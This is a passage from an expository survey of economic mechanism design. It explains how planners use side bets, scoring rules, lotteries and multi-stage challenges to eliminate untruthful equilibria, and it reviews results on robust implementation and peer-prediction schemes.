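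Both types of bidder prefer this equilibrium to the honest one, which pays them nothing on average. The seller gets 4 for the painting and hands back 4 in side payments, so he earns nothing from the sale. Larger side payments would strengthen the incentive to be honest in the good equilibrium, but they would also cost him more in this one.

### Repairing contracts with several agents

Joel Demski and David Sappington encountered this problem in 1984 in a model of a principal who employs two agents. Each agent has private information about his own working conditions. Because these conditions are correlated, the principal can save money by making each agent's pay depend on the other's report or output. But the cheapest contract that makes honesty an equilibrium may have another equilibrium in which both agents lie and are better off. Demski and Sappington addressed this by making honesty one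 agent's best choice whatever the other did, which costs the principal more.

In 1988 Ching-to Ma, John Moore and Stephen Turnbull showed how to avoid the extra cost by letting an agent send messages other than a type. Separately that year, Ma studied hidden effort when agents can observe each other's work but the principal can't. In 1990 Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein developed the general approach, which they called augmented revelation mechanisms. Agents still report their types, and the extra messages remove unwanted equilibria.

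D'Aspremont and colleagues use such messages in a simple mechanism. Each agent reports a type and may also propose a side bet, which pays her an amount that depends on the others' reports. The others share the cost equally. As in Jackson's mechanism, the planner runs an honesty test, accepting a bet only if it would lose money on average for every type the proposer might have.

If everyone is honest, nobody wants to bet. If both analysts always report high, however, the senior analyst can propose a bet in which she receives 1 if her colleague reports H and pays 3 if he reports L. The planner accepts because the senior analyst would expect to lose against an honest colleague whichever signal she had seen: 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 after H and 1/3 − 2 = −5/3 after L. Since her colleague always reports high, she wins 1 for certain. A larger stake would win her more, and there is no largest bet, so she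 has no best reply and always reporting high is no longer an equilibrium. The same approach works against any deception under which some type is never reported, because an agent can bet that it won't be.

Under a relabelling deception, every type is still reported, so the bet has to exploit how often each one is reported. Take the lopsided prior from earlier, with 1/2 on HH, 1/4 on LL and 1/8 on each mixed profile. An analyst who has seen H thinks her colleague saw H with probability 4/5, and one who has seen L thinks he saw L with probability 2/3. If both always lie, a senior analyst who has seen H expects her colleague to report L with probability 4/5. If he were honest, she would expect him to report L with probability at most 2/3, whichever signal she had seen. She proposes a bet in which she receives 1 if he reports L and pays 3 if he reports H.

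| Senior analyst has seen | Expected from the bet if colleague is honest | Expected if colleague always lies |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1/5 − 12/5 = −11/5 | 4/5 − 3/5 = 1/5 |
| L | 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 | 1/3 − 2 = −5/3 |

The bet passes the test, and one of her types gains from it under the lie, so always-lie goes the same way as always-high.

D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that the planner can turn any incentive-compatible direct mechanism with a balanced budget into one with a unique equilibrium if

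p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) ≠ p(θ₋ᵢ′ | θᵢ′) whenever θ₋ᵢ ≠ θ₋ᵢ′.

That is, the probabilities an agent gives to two different profiles of the others' types are never equal, even if she gives them as different types. Nearly all priors satisfy this, but Yan's doesn't. Under his prior, an analyst who has seen H gives a probability of 2/3 to the other having seen H, and an analyst who has seen L gives the same probability to the other having seen L.

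The proof relies on unbounded bets, so Jackson's objection to contests in which nobody has a best reply also applies to this mechanism.

### Consistent deceptions

Hitoshi Matsushima worked out in 1993 which deceptions a planner cannot defeat with side payments alone. Call a deception α consistent if, for every agent i, every type θᵢ and every profile of reports r₋ᵢ,

Pr(α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) = r₋ᵢ | θᵢ) = Pr(θ₋ᵢ = r₋ᵢ | αᵢ(θᵢ)).

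The left side is the probability that type θᵢ assigns to the reports r₋ᵢ when the others follow the deception. The right side is the probability that the type she imitates would assign to those reports if the others were honest. In a consistent deception, each type therefore expects the same reports from deceptive agents as the type she imitates would expect from honest ones.

For the two analysts, with Yan's prior, the comparison looks like this:

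| Deception | True type | Type she reports | Her chance of hearing H | Chance the imitated type expects from an honest colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lie | H | L | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always lie | L | H | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always high | H | H | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always high | L | H | 1 | 2/3 |

Always-lie is consistent and always-high is not.

If a deception is inconsistent, some type θᵢ who imitates a type t expects different reports from those that t would expect from honest agents. There is always a bet on the others' reports that breaks even under t's expectations and makes money under θᵢ's. So θᵢ can object by asking to be treated as type t with a small bet of this kind added. Under the deception, she gets her existing outcome plus an expected profit on the bet. The objection also passes the honesty test. A true t would get her usual outcome and break even on the bet. If honesty was strictly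 better for any other type, she would lose by being treated as t, and a small enough bet can't make up the loss.

This argument needs strict self-selection, which is incentive compatibility with every inequality strict. Kim (2013) gives Matsushima's theorem in *A Sufficient Condition for Bayesian Implementation with Side Payments*: in an environment with side payments, under strict self-selection, the condition he identified is equivalent to Bayesian monotonicity. Since an agent can undermine every inconsistent deception, the planner has to check Bayesian monotonicity only for the consistent ones. (Kim finds a counterpart for independent types that requires only ordinary self-selection.)

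An agent's objection to a consistent deception has to come from her preferences. She holds the same beliefs about the reports as the type she imitates, so the planner can tell the two types apart only if their preferences differ, much as in Maskin's setting. The two types of analyst have the same preferences, so they have no objection to always-lie.

Always-high is inconsistent, but the argument works only if the planner can charge an agent who loses her bet. Yan's board can only pay its analysts non-negative amounts. To gain under always-high, the senior analyst would have to receive more than 1 when her colleague reports H. But the honesty test limits her expected pay to 2/3 when she has seen H. Since he would then report H with probability 2/3, she would have to pay something when he reports L. The board can't charge her, so an objection to the pooling equilibria has to come from another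 employee, one who cares what the firm does or what it pays.

Almost any change in the prior makes always-lie inconsistent, though sometimes only slightly. If the prior puts probability 0.34 on HH, 0.32 on LL and 0.17 on each mixed profile, the senior analyst could bet that her colleague will report L, receiving 1 if he does and paying b if he doesn't. In an honest pair, an analyst who has seen L would take the bet only if b were below about 1.88. In a lying pair, an analyst who has seen H would take it if b were below 2. The planner has to know the prior well enough to set b between these two values.

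### Starting from one agent who is honest anyway

The bad equilibria in these schemes arise because each agent's best report depends on what the others report. *Mechanism Design with Side Payments* (Matsushima 2005, published in 2007) avoids this by starting from an agent whose honesty doesn't depend on anyone else's.

Suppose there are at least three agents with private values and the planner wants the efficient decision, meaning the one with the largest total benefit. She pays the first agent the total benefit that the others would get from the decision, as calculated from the reports. The first agent then wants whatever is best for the group, so reporting her type truthfully is best for her whatever the others report. The planner pays each of the other agents according to how well their report predicts the first agent's report. Matsushima uses a quadratic scoring rule, which treats a reported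 type as a forecast of the first agent's report and penalises it by the squares of its errors. With the analysts' beliefs, reporting H scores −2/9 if the first agent reports H and −8/9 if she reports L, and reporting L scores the reverse. An agent who has seen H expects −4/9 from reporting honestly and −2/3 from lying. The planner multiplies these scores by a number large enough that the expected loss from lying outweighs anything the agent could gain by changing the decision.

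Honesty is now the only outcome that survives two rounds of deleting dominated strategies, and the mechanism needs no bets, contests or objections. The other agents can't coordinate on always reporting high or on swapping the names of the types, because they are scored against the first agent's report, and the first agent reports honestly. The planner can also balance the budget. The result requires only that honesty is dominant for the first agent and that any two types of each other agent hold different beliefs about the first agent's type. Matsushima's 1992 mechanism with Abreu needs many rounds. He wanted few because experiments suggest that people may stop reasoning after two or three.

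An even weaker assumption is enough if the planner accepts a small chance of a different outcome. Suppose the first agent's types fall into two groups that would choose differently between two lotteries with money attached. The planner asks her to choose and carries out her choice with a small probability ε. She answers honestly because her choice might be carried out. The planner scores the other agents' type reports against this answer, then scores the first agent's full type report against another agent's. Three rounds of deletion leave only honest reports, and the planner gets the wanted outcome with probability 1 − ε.

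At least one agent's type still has to affect what she wants. Matsushima notes that if types contain no information relevant to payoffs, the planner can uniquely implement only constant social choice functions by iterated deletion, because the deletion cannot begin. The two analysts are in this position. Side bets could still remove their bad equilibria under the lopsided prior, but only if we assume that the analysts play an equilibrium. Iterated deletion does not need that assumption.

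### Asking again after the first report

In all the mechanisms so far, agents send their messages at the same time. *Extensive Form Implementation in Incomplete Information Environments* (Bergin and Sen, 1998) considers mechanisms with several stages, in which agents can learn from early reports before acting again. It starts with an agent who is equally likely to be type a or type b. Whether he reports honestly or swaps the names, he reports each type half the time. But anyone who knows which strategy he is using can conclude from a report of b that he is certainly b if he is honest, and certainly a if he swaps the names.

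A second stage can exploit this. Suppose one agent reports his type, and a second agent would profit from one asset if he is type a and from a different asset if he is type b. After he reports b, her choice of asset reveals what she believes about him, and the planner can make the outcome depend on it. Bergin and Sen's sufficient condition, posterior reversal, therefore uses beliefs after a report, whereas Bayesian monotonicity uses the prior. Posterior reversal mainly requires that, for any deception, some message leads to different beliefs under the deception than under honesty. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after a message that nobody was supposed to send, so for such messages the sets of possible beliefs in the two cases must not overlap. In most of the games Bergin and Sen consider, play never gets past the first stage in equilibrium, and the later stages matter only because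 agents could reach them.

In one of their examples, a two-stage mechanism can implement a social choice function that fails a condition Abreu and Matsushima proved necessary for implementation by simultaneous mechanisms. Each agent's payoff depends on everyone's type, but the differences between her own types average out under her initial beliefs, so her types have the same preferences until she learns something about the other agents' types.

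More stages wouldn't help Yan's board. Swapping the names H and L changes neither his prior nor anyone's payoffs. Suppose that, in any equilibrium of a mechanism with any number of stages, each analyst who has seen H instead behaves as the equilibrium prescribes for L, and vice versa. Everyone faces the same decisions with the same odds as before, so this is also an equilibrium, and it produces the outcomes meant for the swapped profile. To get rid of always-lie, the board needs something that treats H and L differently, such as a signal to an employee about what an analyst has really seen.

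### When no money can change hands

Without payments, what an agent learns about the others from correlation may only help her lie. Kattwinkel and colleagues study a principal who must choose between two options. One agent always wants the first and the other always wants the second, as when a manager divides a fixed budget between two departments. The better option for the principal depends on both agents' types.

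In their example, each agent is equally likely to be type 1 or type −1, and the principal wants the first option exactly when the types match. If types are independent, she can ask the agents for their types. Each agent thinks the reports are equally likely to match whichever type he reports, so he has no reason to lie. Now suppose each agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other's type differs from his own. The agent who wants the first option wants the reports to match, so he lies about his type. Honest reporting is then no longer an equilibrium, so the principal can't even partially implement her choice.

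No other way of using the reports would help her. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, and each agent could ignore his type and report at random. Honest reporting must leave each agent at least as well off as random reporting, and because their gains cancel out, it can't leave either better off. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that an incentive-compatible mechanism must therefore leave every type of both agents indifferent between all reports, with the same chance x̄ of the first option.

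Fix one agent's report, and let u and v be the chances of the first option when the other agent reports 1 and −1. Types 1 and −1 of the reporting agent must both expect x̄, so

0.4u + 0.6v = x̄ and 0.6u + 0.4v = x̄.

The only solution is u = v = x̄. The same calculation shows that, under any full-rank prior, the principal has to ignore the reports and choose the first option with a constant probability. More generally, if every belief an agent might hold under one prior is a weighted sum of the beliefs he might hold under another, any mechanism that is incentive compatible under the second prior is also incentive compatible under the first. The principal has the most mechanisms to choose from when types are independent and the fewest when the prior has full rank, the condition under which Crémer and McLean's seller could take the whole surplus.

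## 1992 to 2023: results that depend on exact beliefs, and results that do not

A planner who uses bets to defeat a deception must know what honest agents believe, and a small mistake can reverse the effect. Under the nearly symmetric prior from earlier, with probability 0.34 on HH and 0.32 on LL, a bet that pays the senior analyst 1 if her colleague reports L and costs her 1.94 otherwise attracts her only if both are lying. If the planner has swapped these two probabilities, each is off by only two percentage points, but an honest analyst who has seen L would break even at a stake of 2, so she takes the bet and honest reporting is disrupted. A lying analyst who has seen H would break even at 1.88, so she refuses the bet and the deception survives.

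Early attempts to require less of the planner relaxed the conditions she placed on outcomes. Only later work addressed what she knows about agents' beliefs.

### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

A planner can virtually implement a social choice function F if, for every ε > 0, she can fully implement some rule whose outcome probabilities are within ε of F's at every profile. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) proved that she can virtually implement any social choice function under complete information, with three or more agents and very weak assumptions about preferences.

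The judgment of Solomon, where no objection could expose a false claim for Alpha, shows what the small margin buys. Alpha would rather see Beta get the baby than see it cut in half only if she is the mother. Solomon could offer her that choice and carry out her answer one time in a thousand. If the answer affected nothing else she cared about, she would give it honestly. The repeated reports and small penalties in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism keep the rest of the decision from spoiling such answers. (Solomon would need a third informed person for their theorem to apply.)

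Virtual implementation requires the planner to commit to outcomes that everyone will know are highly inefficient when the time comes. King Solomon, for example, might have to cut the baby in half once in a thousand cases. Abreu and Matsushima acknowledge this difficulty, as Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) note in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*. The 2012 paper also cites Jackson's point that virtual implementation can fail if agents' preferences over lotteries depart even slightly from expected utility.

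When types are private, incentive compatibility remains necessary, and Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, found it almost sufficient. Serrano and Vohra (2001), in *Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, gave a severe exception, an environment in which a planner can virtually implement only constant functions, which ignore the agents' types.

Serrano and Vohra's *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (2002) then identified exactly what a planner needs. The extra condition is virtual monotonicity, which resembles Bayesian monotonicity except that the objector may compare her proposal with another incentive-compatible rule x instead of with F. The planner mixes a little of x into F, so that an objection to x becomes an objection to the mixture.

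They also give a simpler condition that guarantees this one. Let Uᵢ(θᵢ) be the list of payoffs that agent i of type θᵢ expects from each outcome if the planner imposes it regardless of anybody's report. The environment satisfies type diversity if no two different types of the same agent are related by

Uᵢ(θᵢ) = β·Uᵢ(θᵢ′) + γ, with β > 0.

Two types related in this way rank all lotteries identically. If no two types are, the planner can design a menu with one lottery for each type, which that type strictly prefers to the others on the menu. The planner assigns each agent the lottery for her reported type and carries out the lotteries with a small probability. An agent who misreports gets a lottery meant for another type, so she would gain by asking for her own, while an honest agent already has the one she likes best. An agent's lottery doesn't depend on what the others report, so with private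 values this step works whatever the agents believe about each other. The planner still needs to know their beliefs to check that F is incentive compatible.

Nearly all environments with at least three outcomes satisfy type diversity. The two analysts' environment does not, because they want only money. A cleverer use of lotteries would not help Yan's board either, because lotteries fail for the same reason multi-stage mechanisms do, which is the symmetry between H and L.

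### Types that no mechanism can tell apart

In most of the models so far, an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and her own type. With interdependent payoffs, it also depends on what the other agents know. For example, a rival's geological survey may contain information about how much an oil field is worth to a bidder. The agent's preferences then depend on her beliefs about the others' types, and two of her types may have the same preferences for different reasons.

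Serrano and Vohra study an example of this kind, first given by Palfrey and Srivastava. Three agents choose between outcomes a and b. Each agent is independently of type b with probability q = 0.8, and otherwise of type a. All three earn 1 if the outcome matches the majority of their types and 0 if it does not. An agent of type a believes that b matches the majority with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and an agent of type b believes this with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Both types therefore prefer b, and because there are only two outcomes, they rank all lotteries the same way. If everyone always reports b, the planner always chooses b, and no agent can propose anything they would prefer.

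A small change to the rule gives some agents a reason to object when everyone always reports b. Let the changed rule, x, choose the majority's outcome with probability 0.96 and the other outcome with probability 0.04, and let an agent ask for b outright instead. Under honest reporting, x gives every agent 0.96, while b is worth 0.64 to type a and 0.96 to type b, so neither gains by asking. But if everyone always reports b, x produces b with probability 0.96, and an agent of type b expects 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 0.923, so she gains by asking for b. Serrano and Vohra show that the same comparison rules out every other deception, so the planner can virtually implement majority rule.

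This success depends on agents playing a pure-strategy equilibrium in a mechanism that includes a contest over whole numbers. A planner who relies only on agents deleting dominated strategies faces a stricter test. Abreu and Matsushima called this test measurability, and Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, explain it as a sorting procedure. The planner first puts an agent's types into the same group if they rank all fixed lotteries alike. She then splits a group if its types differ in how they rank lotteries that depend on the other agents' groups, and repeats this step until no group splits. F must give the same outcomes to types that remain in the same group. In the majority example, the first step leaves each agent with a single group and the second step cannot split it, so only constant functions pass.

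Adding a third outcome c, worth nothing to anyone, would be enough to separate the types. The designer could offer an agent a choice between a for certain and a coin toss between b and c. Type a would choose a, which gives it an expected value of 0.36, compared with 0.32 from the coin toss. Type b would choose the coin toss, which gives it 0.48, compared with 0.04 from a.

Examples like this made measurability look like a technicality, since a small change to the environment usually restores it. Bergemann and Morris are less convinced, because this argument assumes that everybody, including the planner, knows which beliefs go with which preferences. The claim that nearly all priors allow a seller to take the whole surplus relies on the same assumption.

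### A small doubt about the facts

Under complete information, a planner can implement almost any social choice function, including ones that are not Maskin monotonic, if agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Chung and Ely (2002) asked what happens to such results when agents are only almost certain of the state.

Their example has two agents, two states of the world and three outcomes.

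| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking, best first | c, a, b | c, a, b |
| Agent 2's ranking, best first | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| Outcome the planner wants | a | c |

Outcome a keeps its place in both rankings when the state changes, so monotonicity would require the planner to want it in state 2 as well. She wants c, and uses this mechanism to get it:

| | Agent 2 chooses left | Agent 2 chooses right |
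|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses top | a | a |
| Agent 1 chooses bottom | b | c |

In state 2, right is never worse than left for agent 2, and it is better if agent 1 chooses bottom. Agent 1 therefore expects right, chooses bottom, and gets c. In state 1, agent 2 chooses left for a similar reason, and agent 1 chooses top because he prefers a to b. (Top, left) is also a Nash equilibrium in state 2, but the planner can dismiss it because left is a dominated strategy for agent 2.

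Now suppose agent 2 has seen evidence of state 2 but leaves one chance in a thousand that it is state 1. She values her first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. If agent 1 chooses top in state 2 and bottom in state 1, left gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 1 = 1.999, and right gives her 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 0 = 1.998. Left is therefore no longer dominated, and the same would be true if the chance were one in a million. The planner can't rule out the equilibrium in which the agents always choose top and left, which gives outcome a in both states.

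Chung and Ely prove that if agents are never indifferent between outcomes, any mechanism that implements in this way a function that is not Maskin monotonic gains a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt.

The proof works only if agents are unsure of their own preferences, as agent 2 is here. If each agent knows her own preferences and is unsure only about the others', a dominated strategy stays dominated. The result is therefore much less of a concern for a planner in Yan's private-values setting. In contracts, uncertainty about one's own preferences is often realistic, because an employer's future profit may depend on how hard a worker has tried, which the worker probably knows a little better than the employer does.

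### Challenges in several stages

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that a planner can also implement rules that are not Maskin monotonic by letting agents challenge each other in stages. Aghion and colleagues examine an example due to Oliver Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the planner wants the buyer to pay exactly what it is worth to him. If the good is worth 14 rather than 10, trade at 10 is more attractive to the buyer and the seller's preferences are the same, so a Maskin monotonic rule would still select trade at 10, but the planner's rule requires a price of 14.

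The buyer first announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14. If he says "low", he pays 10 unless the seller challenges him. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller receives the 6 and the buyer's fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges him, he buys, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than the 7 he expects from the coin toss. The seller foresees this and challenges, since she will collect 15 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, when honesty would have given him 0. If the good is really worth 10 and the seller challenges, the buyer refuses, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than 5, and the seller expects 5 − 9 = −4. When both reason backwards from the last stage,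 honesty is therefore the only outcome.

That reasoning fails if the buyer and seller see separate signals of the value, even if both signals are nearly always right. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's. In Aghion and colleagues' model, when the chance of a disagreement is about one in a hundred, a seller who has seen "high" but knows that the buyer saw "low" puts the probability of a low value at 99.5 per cent. If buyers were honest, she would therefore believe an announcement of "low" whatever she had seen, and would not challenge it. But then a buyer who has seen "high" can say "low" and save 4. No equilibrium has honest announcements, or even nearly honest ones, even if the players can randomise.

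Another kind of noise creates a bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the two signals disagree, the low one is usually correct. In this equilibrium, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did, he would conclude that she had seen a low signal and that the good was worth 10 after all. He would refuse it, because buying would leave him with 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 and refusing with 5 − 9 = −4. The seller could expect at best 7 − 9 = −2 from a challenge, so she takes the 10. A buyer who knew the value could not have drawn this conclusion, because he would have learned nothing about the good from the seller's actions.

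Aghion and colleagues extend the result to every finite multi-stage mechanism implementing a function that is not Maskin monotonic. For each such mechanism, some arbitrarily small noise produces a bad equilibrium, even when agents must draw reasonable conclusions from every move. Experimenters later tested such mechanisms in the laboratory.

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) proves that a planner who can use lotteries and payments can fully implement every Maskin-monotonic function with a finite mechanism. Each agent reports her own preferences and a full profile of everyone's preferences. The report of her own preferences replaces the whole number in Maskin's contest. The rules make agents report truthfully in any candidate for an unwanted equilibrium, and comparing the truthful reports then shows that the equilibrium could not have occurred. No payments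 take place in equilibrium. The result still holds when agents randomise or have small doubts about the state. So when information is nearly complete and payments are available, a planner can safely implement these functions and no others.

### Mechanisms that work for every belief

Adding noise around complete information departs only slightly from a known situation. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris instead considered a planner who knows which types are possible and how they affect the agents' valuations, but nothing about the agents' beliefs. According to *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation* (Ollár and Penta, 2023), they proved in 2005 that such a planner can partially implement F only if F is ex post incentive compatible. This means that if the others report honestly, no agent would regret doing the same, even after learning everyone's type.

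The analysts' payment rule fails this test at once. An analyst who learns that her colleague saw the opposite sign wishes she had lied.

Ruling out bad equilibria requires a further condition, as in the Bayesian case. Bergemann and Morris (2003), in *Robust Implementation*, identified a counterpart of Bayesian monotonicity for equilibria in which nobody would regret her strategy after learning the others' types. The requirement in the 2009 paper is stricter, because every equilibrium must be good whatever the agents believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. This is equivalent to looking at rationalizable strategies, those that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' types and remaining strategies. Two types of an agent are strategically indistinguishable if, in every mechanism, they share at least one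 rationalizable message. Under mild further assumptions, a planner can virtually implement F exactly when F is ex post incentive compatible and treats indistinguishable types alike.

Whether types are distinguishable depends on how strongly payoffs depend on other people's types. Suppose each of n agents has a type between 0 and 1 and values a good at

θᵢ + γ·(sum of the others' types).

Bergemann and Morris show that all types are distinguishable if |γ| < 1/(n − 1), and that none are otherwise.

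With three agents the threshold is 1/2. At γ = 1/2, an agent of type 0 who is sure that both others are of type 1 values the good at 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1. An agent of type 1 who is sure that both others are of type 0 also values it at 1, so no choice among lotteries will separate the two. The planner can't rely on the other agents' behavior to tell them apart, because those agents' types 0 and 1 can behave alike for the same reason.

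At γ = 1/4, beliefs about the others can change an agent's valuation by at most 1/2, so the planner can separate any two types that are more than 1/2 apart. Each agent's behaviour then reveals that agent's type to within 1/2. With this narrower range, differences in belief about the others can change a valuation by only 1/4, so the planner can separate types more than 1/4 apart. The remaining uncertainty halves at every step. In a large class of economic environments, this contraction lets the planner get exactly the outcome she wants with the direct mechanism, as long as ex post incentive compatibility holds strictly.

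With private values γ is zero, and any two types with different preferences are distinguishable. The analysts' two types are not.

It is extreme to assume that a planner knows nothing about agents' beliefs. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, assume she knows what agents might believe about each other's payoff types, but not what they believe about each other's beliefs. With at least three outcomes, she can then virtually implement any incentive-compatible social choice function in nearly all environments. Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2020), in *Interim Rationalizable Implementation of Functions*, attribute the contrast between this result and Bergemann and Morris's to whether one may neglect cases in which different types have the same preferences given their beliefs. They also find a social choice function that fails Bayesian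 monotonicity but that a planner can implement in rationalizable strategies. The mechanism that implements it has no equilibrium, so a planner who required one could not use that mechanism.

### Using a little knowledge of beliefs

Ollár and Penta take an intermediate approach in which the planner uses the direct mechanism and changes only the payments, without contests or extra messages. The example below is of the kind they study, but with simpler numbers.

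Three neighbours report types between 0 and 1, and the planner chooses the size x of a park, which costs x²/2. Neighbour i values the park at (θᵢ + γᵢⱼθⱼ + γᵢₖθₖ)·x, where θᵢ is i's own type and γᵢⱼ is the weight i puts on j's type. The neighbours are arranged in a circle, and each puts a weight of 0.8 on the next neighbour's type and −0.4 on the previous one's, perhaps because people enjoy a park more if the neighbours on one side are sociable and less if those on the other side are. The efficient size is 1.4 times the sum of the three types.

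The planner could start from generalised Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the standard way to make honest reporting compatible with an efficient decision. If mᵢ is neighbour i's report, these pay her

−1.4·(mᵢ²/2 + mᵢ·(0.8mⱼ − 0.4mₖ)).

Setting the derivative of her total payoff to zero gives her best report:

mᵢ = θᵢ + 0.8(θⱼ − mⱼ) − 0.4(θₖ − mₖ),

cut off at 0 and 1. If the others are honest, both brackets vanish and she is honest too, whatever she believes about their types. If they are not, she adjusts her report to correct for their errors. A neighbour of type 0 might think that the next neighbour is of type 1 but reports 0, and that the previous one is of type 0 but reports 1. Her best report would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so she reports 1. With suitable beliefs, any type could make any report.

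The contraction condition for these payments is |γᵢⱼ| + |γᵢₖ| < 1 for every agent. If the weights were 0.4 and −0.2, their absolute values would sum to 0.6. An agent who expected the others to misreport by at most 1 would then misreport by at most 0.6. Applying the same reasoning to every agent would lower the bound to 0.36, and so on until only honest reports remained. With weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 1.2, and the errors need not shrink.

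Suppose, though, that the planner knows that every neighbour expects the others' types to average 0.5. She can replace mⱼ and mₖ in the payment formula with 0.5. The best report becomes

mᵢ = θᵢ + 0.8(E[θⱼ] − 0.5) − 0.4(E[θₖ] − 0.5) = θᵢ.

The others' reports no longer affect each neighbour's best report, so she should be honest whatever she thinks they will say. Ollár and Penta (2014) describe the general method in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*. The planner starts with the standard payments, compensates each agent for the influence of the others' reports, and charges her a fee equal to the compensation that someone of her reported type would expect. The planner needs only a few summary statistics, such as an average, and might estimate them from past results of the mechanism.

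If the average is wrong, the mechanism no longer gives exactly the right outcome. For example, if everyone expects 0.6, each neighbour's best report is θᵢ + 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = θᵢ + 0.04, unless this exceeds 1, and the park is on average roughly 7 per cent too large. But everyone still has only one sensible report, so the mistake does not bring back multiple equilibria. In the bet between the analysts, by contrast, an error of two percentage points was enough to reverse the effect the planner intended.

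The planner can manage with less. Suppose she doesn't know the average, but knows that each neighbour believes the other two types come from the same distribution, whatever it is. Each neighbour then expects θⱼ − θₖ to be zero. By adding 1.4 × 0.6 × mᵢ(mⱼ − mₖ) to the original payment, the planner changes the best report to

mᵢ = θᵢ + 0.2·E[θⱼ − mⱼ] + 0.2·E[θₖ − mₖ].

The two weights have changed from 0.8 and −0.4 to 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is still 0.4, but they now have the same sign. If reports are off by at most 1, best responses to them are therefore off by at most 0.4, and repeating the argument lowers the bound to 0.16, then 0.064. Only honest reports survive, and this time the result does not depend on what the average is.

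Ollár and Penta prove that with this limited knowledge a planner can redistribute an agent's weights but cannot change their sum. Her best plan is to put each agent's whole sum on the agent whose own sum is smallest, and that agent's sum on the agent with the next smallest. Whether she can fully implement F then depends only on these two agents. If at least one agent has private values, she can fully implement F whenever it meets the incentive condition. Matsushima's scheme similarly scores everyone against a single agent who has a dominant reason to be honest, but he needed to know the agents' beliefs to set the scores.

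### Agents who must pay to learn the facts

All these results assume that agents already know their types or the state. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, consider two investigators who can learn, at a cost, whether a defendant is guilty. A court could convict if both report "guilty" and acquit if both report "innocent". It could also pay each investigator a reward R if their reports agree. If R is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both investigate and tell the truth.

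Even a small chance that one investigator is biased can destroy the equilibrium in which both investigate and report truthfully. Suppose the first investigator is, on rare occasions, a friend of the defendant who always reports "innocent". In some circumstances, the second investigator thinks it slightly more likely than not that the first is the friend. She then expects him to report "innocent" more often than not, so she reports "innocent" without investigating. In other circumstances, an unbiased first investigator thinks it slightly more likely than not that she holds this belief, so he also reports "innocent" without investigating. The same reasoning extends to further circumstances until both always report "innocent", however rare the friend is.

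Pei and Strulovici repair the mechanism by having the court acquit unless both investigators say "guilty", and pay them more for agreeing on "guilty" than on "innocent". The higher reward for "guilty" limits how far the friend's influence spreads. An investigator who wants a conviction can't secure one alone, so if he expects an honest colleague, he has no reason to accuse an innocent defendant. Mechanisms of this sort, with an extra message to handle investigators whose costs are unexpectedly high, can approximate any social choice function, provided that unusual preferences are rare and one state is initially more likely than any other.

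That is partial implementation, and full implementation is impossible if the investigators care only about money and effort. Suppose neither investigates. In any finite mechanism the court uses, their choice of messages then has an equilibrium, possibly with randomising. Neither could gain by learning the truth, because neither the other's message nor her own payoff depends on it. So not investigating is always an equilibrium, much as always-high is for the two analysts. Pei and Strulovici find that the same happens if learning the truth takes too much effort, whatever the investigators care about. Otherwise, the court can avoid this equilibrium if at least one investigator cares directly about whether the verdict is right and his preferences fit the court's aims closely enough. It can then rely on his report alone.

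## 2005 to 2023: experiments on bad equilibria and on knowing others' types

Theory can list a mechanism's equilibria, but experiments are needed to show which ones people play. Most of the evidence on pooling comes from peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people for how well their reports match or predict others' reports. The board's payments to its two analysts are a simple case.

### Paying reviewers to predict each other

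Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published 2005). They had in mind websites that want honest product reviews but have nothing to check them against. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if it is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A buyer who has had a bad experience therefore still thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the website simply paid her for agreeing with the next review, she would claim that her experience was good.

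In Miller and colleagues' mechanism, the planner converts each review into a forecast of the next reviewer's report. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the next reviewer will report "good" with probability 0.54, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 0.71. The planner pays the reviewer the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next reviewer's actual report. If the next reviewer is honest, a buyer with a bad experience expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying. The planner can add a constant so that nobody loses money, and multiply the scores to make forming an opinion worthwhile.

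Pooling remains an equilibrium under this refinement. If everyone always reports "good", each reviewer scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, and would score less by reporting "bad". Honest reviewers score lower, averaging about −0.63. Miller and colleagues still expected people to be honest, because reviewers can rarely communicate and many prefer to tell the truth.

### Trick or treat

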